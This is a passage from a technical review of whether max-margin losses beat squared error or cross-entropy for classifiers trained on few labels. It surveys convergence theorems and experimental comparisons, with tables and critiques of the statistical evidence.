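The guarantee improves if no input has a nearly random label, meaning that |g| is above some δ > 0 for every input. The excess error is then at most the excess squared error divided by δ. For example, when δ = 0.5, an excess squared error of 0.01 guarantees an excess error below 2%. If f is also within δ of g everywhere, it has the right sign for every input, so the excess error is zero.

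Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025) use this condition in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* and call it the hard margin condition, though it describes how certain the labels are. With δ = 0.2, each input's likelier label must have a probability above 60%, so up to 40% of the labels could be wrong. García and Petersen's margin condition instead concerns the distance of inputs from a boundary, and their labels have no noise. The two conditions are related when label probabilities vary smoothly. A probability then can't go from 40% to 60% without passing through the values in between, which the hard margin condition excludes, so there must be a gap between inputs on the two sides.

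For networks trained with squared error and a weight penalty, Tepakbong and colleagues prove that the excess error shrinks like n to the power -a, where a can be arbitrarily large if the label probability is smooth enough. Earlier such results for squared error covered only very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. If the label probabilities come from a network that the trained one can reproduce exactly, the excess error shrinks exponentially in n. Under a weaker condition that allows a few inputs with nearly random labels, the exponent a they prove stays below 1, and the rate is slightly slower than the best possible.

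Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that networks trained with the hinge loss reach the best possible rate under this weaker condition, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the label probability is built in stages from simple functions, each of which depends on only a few variables or takes a maximum. The rate depends on how rare uncertain labels are, which they measure with an exponent s such that the share of inputs with |g| below t is at most a constant times t^s.

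If the simple functions depend on four variables and have a smoothness of 2, the excess error shrinks like n^(-0.25) at s = 0, which allows any amount of noise. At s = 1 the rate is n^(-0.4), and it approaches n^(-1) as s grows. Cutting the excess error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many examples at s = 0, about 320 times as many at s = 1, and ten times as many in the limit. These rates don't depend on the number of input dimensions. For the logistic loss, the same team had proved only n^(-1/6) at s = 0. They regard this as a point in favour of the hinge loss, although a slower proven rate doesn't show that the error shrinks more slowly with the logistic loss.

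The n^(-1) limit is consistent with the faster rates for squared error because Zhang and colleagues consider the worst distribution for each n, while Tepakbong and colleagues fix the distribution and let n grow, with constants that depend on that distribution. If the distribution can change with n, some kind of input can have a probability of 1/n. About 37% of training sets will not contain that input, and no method can learn its label from those sets.

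Neither theorem shows which objective gives the lower error for a particular small training set. Both assume that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which nobody can check for a real network, and that the size of the network suits the number of examples. Both also leave constants unspecified, so the objective with the faster rate could still have the higher error at 100 labels.

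## What have experiments with few labelled examples shown?

Theory does not settle whether max-margin or squared-error training works better when labels are few, so the case for max-margin training has to rest on experiments. Xiao and Zhu compared a margin objective with squared error in the same network on four two-class datasets, with training sets as small as 14 examples. Few other experiments have made this comparison.

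### Xiao and Zhu's objective

Xiao and Zhu train the network to maximise the following quantity, summed over all training examples:

Σᵢ tᵢ(wᵢ·h)/‖wᵢ‖ - λ Σⱼ zⱼσ(zⱼ)/‖wⱼ‖

The symbols are:

- h is the vector of features, and wᵢ is the weight vector of output unit i.
- tᵢ is the label for that unit. (Xiao and Zhu describe it as the unit's output, but their gradient treats it as a constant, and otherwise the labels wouldn't enter the objective at all.)
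- zⱼ is the weighted sum that reaches hidden unit j, and wⱼ is that unit's weight vector.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) - 0.5 is the hidden unit's output, which lies between -0.5 and 0.5.
- λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Each part of the first term is a geometric margin. The second term is never negative, because z and σ(z) have the same sign, so training shrinks it by pulling the input of every hidden unit towards zero, which restrains the outputs of the hidden layers. Xiao and Zhu include this term because they see each hidden unit as a line fitted to the data, which should pass close to the points.

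### The last layer learns class means

Max-margin training maximises the smallest margin, whereas this objective maximises the sum of the margins, and the two have different solutions. With one output unit, fixed features and labels of +1 and -1, the sum of the margins is (w·s)/‖w‖, where s = y₁h₁ + … + yₙhₙ. This is largest when w points in the same direction as s. If both classes have the same number of examples, that direction is from the average of the negative examples towards the average of the positive ones.

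Such a rule can misclassify a training example that max-margin training gets right. Suppose the positive example is (1, 0), the negative one is (2, -3), and the boundary passes through the origin. Then s = (-1, 3), which gives the positive example a score of -1. The geometric margins are -0.32 and 3.48, which sum to 3.16. The max-margin vector (1, 1) classifies both examples correctly with margins of 0.71 each, but these sum to 1.41. Under Xiao and Zhu's objective, a large margin on one example can outweigh an error on another.

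The slope of their loss has the same size for every score, however far the example already is beyond the boundary. There are therefore no support vectors, and an easy example counts as much as a hard one. The hinge loss behaves like this only when the weight penalty is very strong.

The class-mean rule, or Hebb rule, can work well when labels are few. Meir (1995), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Versus Maximum-Likelihood Estimation*, calculated the errors of several algorithms for training a linear classifier on normally distributed inputs. When each class was spherically symmetric, the Hebb rule beat more complex algorithms that minimise training error. When the classes overlapped heavily, the algorithms with low training error did worse on new data. This agrees with Mai and Liao's two-cloud model, in which the class-mean rule is ideal for spherical clouds.

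If Xiao and Zhu's network does well on small training sets, averaging over all the examples is a likely explanation. Under margin theory, the explanation would instead be a boundary that depends only on the examples nearest to it.

### The accuracy table

The four datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. In Banknote Authentication (1,372 records), the classifier must distinguish genuine from forged banknotes, and in MAGIC (19,020 records), gamma rays from background in simulated telescope data. In ISOLET (7,797 recordings with 618 attributes), it must identify whether a spoken letter is a vowel or a consonant. In FarmAD (3,751 text advertisements with 4,200 word attributes), it must predict whether a website owner approved each advertisement.

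Xiao and Zhu trained on a small random share of each dataset and tested on the rest. Their baselines were a squared-error network with the same structure, a support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. The accuracies below are in percent, with the training shares converted to numbers of examples.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Squared-error network | SVM | AdaBoost | Xiao and Zhu's network |
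|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 137 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Banknote | 27 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Banknote | 14 | 91 | 91 | 81 | 95 |
| MAGIC | 190 | 70 | 76 | 77 | 73 |
| MAGIC | 95 | 68 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| MAGIC | 48 | 67 | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| ISOLET | 780 | 89 | 90 | 85 | 91 |
| ISOLET | 260 | 84 | 81 | 81 | 87 |
| ISOLET | 156 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 85 |
| FarmAD | 750 | 54 | 83 | 78 | 87 |
| FarmAD | 375 | 53 | 81 | 78 | 84 |
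| FarmAD | 125 | 51 | 76 | 69 | 80 |

Their network beats the squared-error network in 11 of the 12 rows and ties in the other. On FarmAD the lead is about 31 points, and on the other three datasets it averages 3.1 points.

The FarmAD gap probably has little to do with overfitting. On a two-class problem, always guessing the more common class is right at least half the time, so the squared-error network, at 51% to 54%, learned almost nothing, even from 750 labels. The SVM reached 83%, so the task is learnable. Xiao and Zhu write that the sigmoid saturates and makes ordinary training "hardly possible" on data with many dimensions, and FarmAD has the most dimensions of the four datasets. Cross-entropy, or squared error on raw scores, would also have avoided that problem.

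On MAGIC, their network scored 73% at all three sizes. Increasing the labels from 48 to 190 raised the SVM from 67% to 76% and AdaBoost from 70% to 77%, so both overtook the network. A class-mean rule would be expected to behave like the network, because its boundary stabilizes quickly but may be in the wrong place. The repository lists 12,332 of the 19,020 records as gamma rays, so answering "gamma ray" every time would score about 65%. With 48 labels, the squared-error network and the SVM scored only 2 points above that.

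ISOLET has a similar problem. Only five of the 26 letters are vowels, and the dataset has nearly the same number of recordings of each letter, so answering "consonant" every time would score about 81%. With 156 labels, the SVM does no better than this, the squared-error network gets 82%, and Xiao and Zhu's network gets 85%. The 85% is a real improvement, but accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are so unequal.

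The SVM column also tests the claim, because the SVM is the only true max-margin classifier in the table. Leaving out FarmAD, the SVM beats the squared-error network in four rows, loses in three and ties in two. With the fewest labels, it ties on Banknote and MAGIC and loses by a point on ISOLET, so its advantage doesn't grow as labels become scarcer. However, the SVM uses a kernel instead of learned features, so the two columns differ in more than the objective.

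Xiao and Zhu don't mention a weight penalty for the squared-error network, and a fair test needs one. They report accuracies averaged over at least five random splits but give no standard deviations, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between splits.

### How much accuracy depends on which examples have labels

A small calculation illustrates the variation. Each example is a single number, and the two classes are normally distributed around -1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is 0, which misclassifies 15.9% of examples. A learner puts the boundary midway between the averages of the positive and negative examples in its training set.

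| Labelled examples per class | Typical shift of the boundary | Error at that shift | Error at twice that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 21.4% | 33.4% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 16.0% | 16.3% |

About one training set in twenty shifts the boundary by more than twice the typical amount. With one label per class, such a training set raises the error from 15.9% to over 33%, but with 50 per class the increase is hardly noticeable. For small shifts, the excess error grows with the square of the shift, so using ten times as many labels cuts the excess to about a tenth. Real problems are harder because the learner must also find the direction of the boundary.

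A random sample may also be unbalanced. Even if two classes are equally common, 18% of random samples of 14 contain four or fewer examples of one class. Many few-label experiments avoid this by drawing the same number from each class.

Jimeno Yepes trained a network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images). The standard deviation over five runs was 1.44 points with 1% of the training set and 0.16 points with the full set.

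If Xiao and Zhu drew five independent splits per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about 0.63 times the standard deviation between splits. Their 4-point lead on Banknote with 14 labels would then be at least twice its standard error only if that standard deviation was about 3 points or less. Using the same splits for both methods would make the comparison more precise, because a bad draw would lower the accuracy of both. The consistency of their results across datasets is some evidence of a real gain, but the table's twelve rows are not independent tests.

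### Shrinking an image training set

Jimeno Yepes gives standard deviations for every result and covers a much wider range of training-set sizes, from 1% to 100% of the data. The baseline is cross-entropy, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about squared error.

The large-margin loss is the modified Huber loss, which equals the squared hinge loss when the score margin m is above -1. Below -1 it equals -4m, so a badly misclassified example has less influence than under the squared hinge loss. For ten classes, Jimeno Yepes uses the one-against-the-rest form.

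Jimeno Yepes also penalises ‖w‖² and the squared lengths of the feature vectors. Penalising both stops the network from shrinking w by enlarging its features. All the networks also use weight decay.

The table gives test accuracy in percent on MNIST digits, for a small convolutional network trained on 1% of the data (600 images).

| Added to the basic training | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
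|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.52 | 91.66 |
| Dropout | 94.36 | 94.75 |
| Norm penalty | 94.89 | 94.17 |
| Augmentation | 95.82 | 96.20 |
| Augmentation and norm penalty | 96.82 | 96.53 |

Changing the loss alone adds 0.14 points, which is less than the standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.48. The norm penalty, dropout and augmentation each add between 2.5 and 4.5 points. The norm penalty helps cross-entropy more than it helps the large-margin loss, and cross-entropy has the best result in the table. This fits the structural risk minimisation argument for limiting weight length whatever the loss.

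The results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable to the margin. The network there is VGG19, a much larger convolutional network with 4,096 features. With augmentation, the test accuracies in percent are:

| Training images | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.50 | 37.25 | 4.75 |
| 2,500 | 49.81 | 54.38 | 4.57 |
| 5,000 | 61.55 | 63.54 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 70.58 | 71.64 | 1.06 |
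| 20,000 | 79.18 | 79.66 | 0.48 |
| 50,000 | 87.09 | 87.10 | 0.01 |

The lead with 500 images is about six times its standard error, and it shrinks steadily as labels are added. Xiao and Zhu predicted this pattern, although against a different baseline. Without augmentation, the lead at 500 images is 1.5 points, well within the noise. The norm penalty makes little difference on this dataset.

The large-margin loss may have done better because its steeper slopes helped the network to train, rather than because it gave a better margin. Training a 19-layer network from random weights on 500 images is difficult. Jimeno Yepes reports only test accuracy in these comparisons, so the tables don't show which explanation is right. They also don't rule out that squared error would have done equally well, since it is identical to the large-margin loss for score margins between -1 and 1.

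### Small tables of measurements

Rimer and Martinez (2006), in *Classification-based objective functions*, compared a margin-like rule, CB1, with squared error on eight UCI datasets of 150 to 7,200 examples. CB1 sends an error signal back through the network only when the network misclassifies a training example. If the third of three classes is correct and the outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, CB1 changes nothing, although squared error would still push the third output towards 1. If the outputs are instead 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, CB1 raises the third and lowers the second, each by an amount proportional to the 0.1 gap between them.

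An optional margin μ requires the correct output to exceed its rivals by at least μ. At μ = 1, CB1 becomes squared-error training, because the requirement is met only when the correct output is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0. With a small μ, CB1 resembles the multiclass hinge loss, but it measures the margin after the sigmoid.

Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 90.7% for squared error, 91.3% for cross-entropy, 92.0% for CB1 with the slope of the sigmoid in its error signal, and 92.2% for CB1 without it. CB1 with the slope beat squared error by an average of 2.5 points on the four smallest datasets (150 to 351 examples) and 0.04 points on the four largest (699 to 7,200). CB1 without the slope beat cross-entropy by an average of 1.1 points on the small datasets and 0.5 on the large ones.

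These figures support Xiao and Zhu's claim, but the evidence is noisy. The biggest gain, 4.7 points, was on a sonar dataset with 208 examples. Rimer and Martinez used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Each sonar test fold has about 21 examples, so a single example changes the fold's score by nearly 5 points. The standard deviation for squared error was 9.4 points, which is what random variation in a test set of that size would produce by itself. Averaging over ten folds and thirty random starts reduces this variation a great deal, but every run uses the same 208 examples.

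Their largest experiment also weakens the link with scarce labels, because CB1 nearly halved the error rate of squared-error training even with plenty of labels. On 277,000 printed characters, the error rate of a single network was 1.38% with squared error, 1.09% with cross-entropy and 0.74% with CB1 at μ = 0.1. CB1 also produced much smaller final weights. In networks trained separately for each character, the average output weight was 0.74 with CB1, 4.16 with cross-entropy and 6.25 with squared error. Updating only when necessary limits the growth of the weights, as Collobert and Bengio showed for the hinge loss.

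In *Experimental Evaluation of Multilayer Perceptrons with Entropic Risk Functionals on Real-World Datasets*, Alexandre, Silva and colleagues compared five methods on 35 datasets of 31 to 1,847 cases and found no statistically significant differences (p = 0.11). The methods were an SVM with a curved boundary and networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error, cross-entropy or one of two less common losses. Average ranks across the datasets, where lower is better, were 3.23 for the SVM, 3.21 for squared error and 2.57 for cross-entropy.

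The SVM had a lower error than the squared-error network on 18 datasets and a higher one on 17. The squared-error network had the lower error on nine of the 14 datasets with fewer than 200 cases, and the SVM had the lower error on 13 of the 21 larger ones, which is the opposite of what Xiao and Zhu would expect.

But the error in this study is the average of the training error and the test error, which Alexandre and colleagues consider a better estimate of the true risk than either one. This average understates the test error of a classifier that overfits. A network with 0% training error and 20% test error gets the same 10% as a classifier with 9% and 11%. The SVM had the smallest gap between training and test error of the five methods, so it must compare better with the networks on test error than on the published average. Overfitting is usually worst on the smallest datasets, which may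 explain why squared error appears to do well there.

Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, compared losses on the same architecture. They trained linear classifiers on five small datasets with squared error, cross-entropy and the Weston-Watkins hinge loss, each without a weight penalty and with penalties of two strengths. They measured effort, the number of gradient steps needed to reach a target accuracy with 99% probability, counting restarts from new random weights. The squared-error classifiers never offered the best trade-off between accuracy and effort, whereas the cross-entropy and hinge classifiers often did. On a wine dataset, only a small neural network and the two hinge classifiers with a penalty ever reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples.

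This counts against squared error, but mostly in terms of speed. The best learning rates in the study were high, usually between 0.1 and 1, and squared error on raw scores becomes unstable at high rates. The highest accuracies also come from the luckiest of many runs, which Poli and Yilmaz themselves call cherry-picking. A least-squares classifier doesn't need gradient descent, because a formula gives the exact solution.

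### One to five examples per class

In a typical few-shot learning task, a network must classify images from five classes it has never seen, given one or five labelled images of each. Meta-learning trains the network for this on thousands of practice tasks built from other classes. In each one, a simple classifier (the head) learns from the few labelled images, using the network's features. Training then adjusts the network so that the head does better on the remaining images.

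*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019) introduced MetaOptNet, a system of this kind that can use either an SVM or ridge regression as the head. The SVM uses the Crammer-Singer loss, and ridge regression is squared error with a weight penalty, so comparing the two heads is close to the comparison needed to test Xiao and Zhu's claim. Either head's solution varies smoothly enough with the features to allow backpropagation through it. Cross-entropy on the remaining images worked best as the outer objective, even when the head was an SVM.

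The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five-class tasks. The rows marked "small" use a four-layer network with 1,600 features. The other rows use a 12-layer residual network, which had 16,000 features on the two ImageNet-based datasets.

| Dataset | Ridge, 1 example per class | SVM, 1 example per class | Ridge, 5 examples per class | SVM, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
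| miniImageNet | 61.41 | 62.64 | 77.88 | 78.63 |
| tieredImageNet | 65.36 | 65.99 | 81.34 | 81.56 |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.6 | 72.0 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| FC100 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| miniImageNet, small | 53.23 | 52.87 | 69.51 | 68.76 |
| tieredImageNet, small | 54.63 | 54.71 | 72.11 | 71.79 |

The SVM is ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons and ridge regression in five, and the SVM's average lead is 0.13 points. Most of the gaps are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The three clear ones are the SVM's two leads on miniImageNet with the larger network and ridge regression's lead of 0.75 points with the small network and five examples per class. The published confidence intervals (about ±0.5 to ±0.7 points) come from averaging over test tasks. They don't include the variation from retraining the network, which could easily be as large as these gaps.

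Accuracy must be averaged over many tasks because the result from a single task is noisy. Each test task here has 75 images to classify, so at 62% accuracy, random variation in which images are drawn alone gives a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

With only five or 25 images and 16,000 features, the theory of high-dimensional features suggests that max-margin and squared-error training should choose similar classifiers. The results are consistent with this, but each head was trained with its own network, so the features differ too. On miniImageNet, a head that compares each image with the class means did worse than both when used with the larger network, reaching 59.25% accuracy with one example per class. With the small network, it matched them or did slightly better.

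Other work has found the same near-tie outside image classification. *Training Data Generating Networks* reconstructs three-dimensional shapes by fitting a small classifier to each one, and in its 2020 experiments an SVM did not significantly improve on ridge regression.

The features matter more than the head, but a head may need features trained to suit it. *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (2020) found that training networks to cluster their features by class appreciably improved few-shot accuracy, with less computation than full meta-learning. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for few-shot audio classification, tests the heads of some methods on the features of others. It warns that a ridge head needs features that are not much stronger in some directions than in others, and can fail numerically on features that were not trained for regression. A comparison of heads on fixed features can therefore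 favour whichever head suits those features.

### Frozen features from large pretrained models

Users with few labelled examples can now often take features from a large pretrained model and train only a small classifier on them, instead of training a whole network.

*Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (2026) tested linear ridge regression on 512 frozen features from an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it reached 77.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points over five draws. Jimeno Yepes's best network, trained from random weights, reached 37.3% with the same number of images. The architectures and image selections differ, but this 40-point gap is much larger than the 5-point gap between losses. Squared-error training on pretrained features can therefore do well with 50 examples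 per class.

With 1,000 labels the accuracy rose to 79.6%. On CIFAR-100 it was 38.6% with 500 labels (five per class) and 45.4% with 1,000. The study's five heads all trained on the same draws, which makes small differences between them easier to detect, but all were versions of squared-error regression and none was an SVM.

Even simple classifiers do well when the features are good. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) classified land from 64 features supplied by a pretrained model. The trained classifiers differed in overall accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, and a single linear boundary did almost as well as a large ensemble of decision trees. Assigning each point to the nearest class average, which requires no iterative training, gave 90.2% accuracy, about three percentage points below the trained classifiers. Accuracy varied more between areas of land than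 between classifiers.

A task can also be too easy to show whether one loss beats another. *Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* defines both a hinge loss and a squared loss for a model with 120 to 360 weights. Its data were 800 gestures from one person, and the model classified all the test gestures correctly.

Max-margin theory first assumed that a flat boundary separates all the training examples, and this is often true of frozen features. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested this for features from 28 layers of a language model on six text datasets, and a linear SVM reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The strict version of max-margin training can therefore be used in most of these cases, though it may produce a different classifier from squared-error training.

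A method's settings can matter more than the choice between such heads. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares several classifiers on frozen text features, over ten random draws of examples. It chooses the penalty for logistic regression by cross-validation within the few labelled examples, so the test set doesn't influence the choice. It also includes LoRA, which retrains a small part of the language model. With its default settings, LoRA trailed by more than 20 percentage points, and the researchers had to search for better settings before including it in the comparison.

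## What have comparisons on full-size benchmarks shown?

Full-size benchmarks have thousands or millions of labels, so they can't directly show what happens with 50 labels. But they have enough test examples to detect small differences, and comparisons on them cover the kinds of network people use. The most direct comparisons of squared error with the hinge loss used kernel machines and predate most of those networks.

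### Kernel machines

A kernel machine is a linear classifier on a large set of features that the kernel fixes in advance, so an SVM and ridge regression can use the same features. Rifkin (2002), in *Everything old is new again*, found the two "essentially equivalent" across a wide range of problems, despite a widespread belief that the SVM would do substantially better. He recommended choosing between them by how much computation each needs.

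In *Regularized Least-Squares Classification*, Rifkin, Yeo and Poggio report test errors, in percent, on two text collections, one with 20 classes and one with 105. They trained one linear classifier per class on progressively smaller training sets and averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

| Collection | Documents per class | SVM | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 800 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
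| 20 Newsgroups | 250 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 100 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 30 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Sector105 | 52 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Sector105 | 20 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| Sector105 | 10 | 34.1 | 33.5 |
| Sector105 | 3 | 65.0 | 64.8 |

Squared error is ahead in all eight rows, by at most 0.7 points. Rifkin and colleagues also tried handling multiple classes differently, by combining two-class classifiers through an error-correcting code. With that method the SVM was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.4 points, and tied in the other. The hinge loss gained no advantage as labels became scarcer, even at three documents per class. This counts against Xiao and Zhu's claim, at least for fixed features.

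The near-tie is unsurprising given the theory of high-dimensional features. Text classifiers usually have a feature for each word in the vocabulary, and most pairs of documents share few distinctive words, so their feature vectors are probably close to perpendicular. The weight penalty makes the two methods even more likely to agree.

Rifkin and colleagues also compared the SVM with squared-error training on telling 4s from other digits, using 7,291 postal digits. They chose the kernel width to suit the SVM and reused it for squared error, which should favour the SVM. Squared error still did as well or better at every trade-off between false alarms and missed 4s.

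The two methods differ more in the time and memory they need. For linear classifiers, squared error only requires solving a system of linear equations, and training 20 classifiers on 15,935 documents took 1,309 seconds, compared with 10,045 for the SVMs. For curved boundaries, the SVM usually needs less time and memory. Solving the squared-error problem directly requires storing the inner products of all pairs of training examples, and prediction requires comparing each new input with every training example, whereas an SVM needs only the support vectors.

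Later kernel experiments gave squared error more support. Que and Belkin (2016), in *Back to the Future*, revisited radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a stored centre. They showed that two common ways of training these networks amount to using data-dependent kernels. According to Hui and Belkin's summary, their experiments favoured squared error over the hinge loss on most tasks. *Spectral-graph Based Classifications* (2017) tested a network of this type, trained by linear regression with a weight penalty, on 14 benchmark datasets. The network performed about as well as an SVM and was much easier to tune.

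### A squared hinge layer in place of softmax

In a neural network, the choice of loss also changes the features. Tang trained convolutional and fully connected networks with either softmax cross-entropy or the squared hinge loss, and the squared hinge loss gave lower error on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Softmax | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
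| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| Facial expressions, contest test set | 28,709 | 29.9 | 28.8 |

The gap on MNIST is 12 of the 10,000 test digits, which could be chance. On CIFAR-10 it is 210 images, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. But Tang gives only one figure per network, so the effect of the random starting weights is unknown. The facial expression gap is about 40 of 3,589 faces, but the squared hinge loss was also ahead by 1.3 points in cross-validation on the training set. Tang's entry, which averaged several margin-trained networks, won the facial expression contest.

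Tang then asked whether the squared hinge loss was a better objective or just easier to minimise. On CIFAR-10, the softmax network was trained to minimise cross-entropy and reached 0.072, against 0.353 for the margin network, but it still made more errors. When Tang continued training the margin network with cross-entropy, its error gradually rose from 11.9% towards 14%.

This is good evidence that the optimiser wasn't at fault, because training moved away from a better classifier it already had. But it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the weight penalty. Tang tuned the penalty separately for each network, and cross-entropy with a different penalty might have stayed closer to 11.9%. The networks were also small (the CIFAR-10 one had two convolutional layers), and the best published error on CIFAR-10 at the time was already about 9.5%.

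### Twelve losses in the same networks

Janocha and Czarnecki (2017), in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, trained identical networks with twelve losses, including the hinge loss, the squared hinge loss, cross-entropy and squared error on raw scores. They used networks with up to five hidden layers of 512 units and dropout on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

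The squared and cubed hinge losses learned fastest in every MNIST network with hidden layers, and squared error was about as fast in networks with more than one hidden layer. The margin losses also tended to have the highest test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the squared and cubed hinge losses trained faster than cross-entropy and produced clearly better networks. Squared error behaved similarly, which Janocha and Czarnecki found surprising. They recommend the squared hinge loss when accuracy is the only concern.

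The result is less surprising given how similar the two losses are. Janocha and Czarnecki's squared hinge loss is zero when the correct class scores at least 1/2 and the others score at most -1/2, while their squared error has targets of 1 and 0. The last layer's bias terms can subtract 1/2 from every score, which turns those targets into 1/2 and -1/2. The two losses are then identical until a score passes its target, after which only squared error penalizes it. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* proves the same relationship for ranking, where the squared-error gradient equals the squared hinge gradient plus a term from the pairs that have already passed the margin. The experiment therefore tests only whether pulling back over-confident scores does harm, and it seems to have done little in these networks.

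Janocha and Czarnecki present their results as curves, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge. They also used the same learning rate, 0.00003, for every loss. Their optimiser, Adam, compensates for differences in overall gradient size between losses, but that rate could still suit some losses better than others.

Janocha and Czarnecki also replaced some of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones. The margin losses were more robust to these than cross-entropy in deep networks, but less robust in linear classifiers. Other rankings also changed with depth. Squared error after softmax was among the best losses with no hidden layers, at 93% test accuracy, but far from the best in deeper networks. They conclude that intuitions from linear models rarely carry over to deep networks, which is also a reason for caution about the exact calculations for linear classifiers.

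### Squared error against cross-entropy

The largest comparison involving squared error is by Hui and Belkin, who trained ten architectures on language, speech and image tasks, five times each with different starting weights. Squared error beat cross-entropy on 17 of 28 tasks and tied with it on five. It did at least as well as cross-entropy on 12 of the 14 language tasks and seven of the eight speech tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the language and image tasks. BERT is a pretrained language model that they trained further on each task.

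| Task | Training examples | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles (text-c5) | 2,100 | BERT | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | BERT | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | Recurrent, with attention | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | Recurrent and convolutional | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | BERT | 94.0 | 93.9 |
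| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Wide residual network | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 50-layer residual network | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | EfficientNet | 74.6 | 77.0 |

The MRPC dataset, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, is the most relevant to learning from few labels. Squared error did better on it with all three networks. With BERT, its lead is about four times the standard error over the five runs, but amounts to only about 29 of the 1,700 test pairs. Squared error did not overfit here, although Xiao and Zhu would expect it to. The dataset of paper titles is even smaller, but the two losses differ by only 0.1 points on it.

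In speech recognition, squared error's advantage over cross-entropy grew with dataset size. On TIMIT, which has 3.2 hours of training speech, the two losses tied on one measure of error and differed by 0.9 points on the other. On 100 hours of audiobooks, a recurrent network had a word error rate of 9.8% with squared error and 10.6% with cross-entropy. A transformer trained on the same recordings did better with cross-entropy, at 9.2% against 9.4%. Hui and Belkin leave open whether the trend is a coincidence.

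Cross-entropy has a clear advantage in only one image result, EfficientNet on ImageNet. Hui and Belkin expect squared error to do better in networks designed and tuned for it. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for EfficientNet.

Results also varied less between runs with squared error than with cross-entropy in 21 of the 28 tasks. For BERT on MRPC, for example, the standard deviation was 0.48 points with squared error and 0.77 with cross-entropy. This would benefit anyone who can do only one training run.

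### When identical losses give different results

Dräger and Dunkelau (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification*, accidentally show how much tuning can matter. They compared four losses on six datasets, and their main finding is that Kullback-Leibler divergence beat cross-entropy on four of the datasets. But the two losses were the same function in these experiments, because the divergence equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the labels, and that entropy was zero because each example had a single certain label.

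Cross-entropy and the divergence still produced very different results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.1% with cross-entropy and 70.1% with the divergence. On a dataset of printed characters in 153 classes, it was 69.2% with cross-entropy and 76.6% with the divergence. Random starting weights don't explain these gaps, because each figure is an average over six runs with a standard error below one point. The most likely cause is the search for settings. For each loss, Dräger and Dunkelau drew 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at random, trained each for 20 epochs and kept the best. Two such searches for the same loss can select different settings, and here that may have caused gaps of 7 or 8 points, far larger than most of the gaps between losses in the other experiments.

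Their squared-error results also call for caution, because they applied squared error after softmax. On the four easier datasets it was within 1.2 points of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it scored exactly 10%, because every network predicted the same class for every image, and on the 153 character classes it scored 11.3%. Tsiolis and colleagues calculated that this version of squared error learns slowly when there are many classes. That may partly explain these results, though ten classes shouldn't be enough to stop learning altogether.

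### Robustness and calibration

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, compared squared error with cross-entropy on accuracy and other measures. They gave each class a target vector instead of targets of 1 and 0, and spaced these vectors as far apart as possible on a sphere. With two classes, this reduces to targets of +1 and -1. They trained each network five times.

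| Dataset | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer residual network | 95.04 | 95.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 95.02 | 93.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50-layer residual network | 78.91 | 79.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 79.65 | 77.89 |

Which loss is more accurate depends on the network. Hui and Belkin found cross-entropy 0.4 points more accurate than squared error on CIFAR-10 with a different wide residual network, but here it is 1.1 points less accurate. Differences this small probably come more from the details of training than from the losses.

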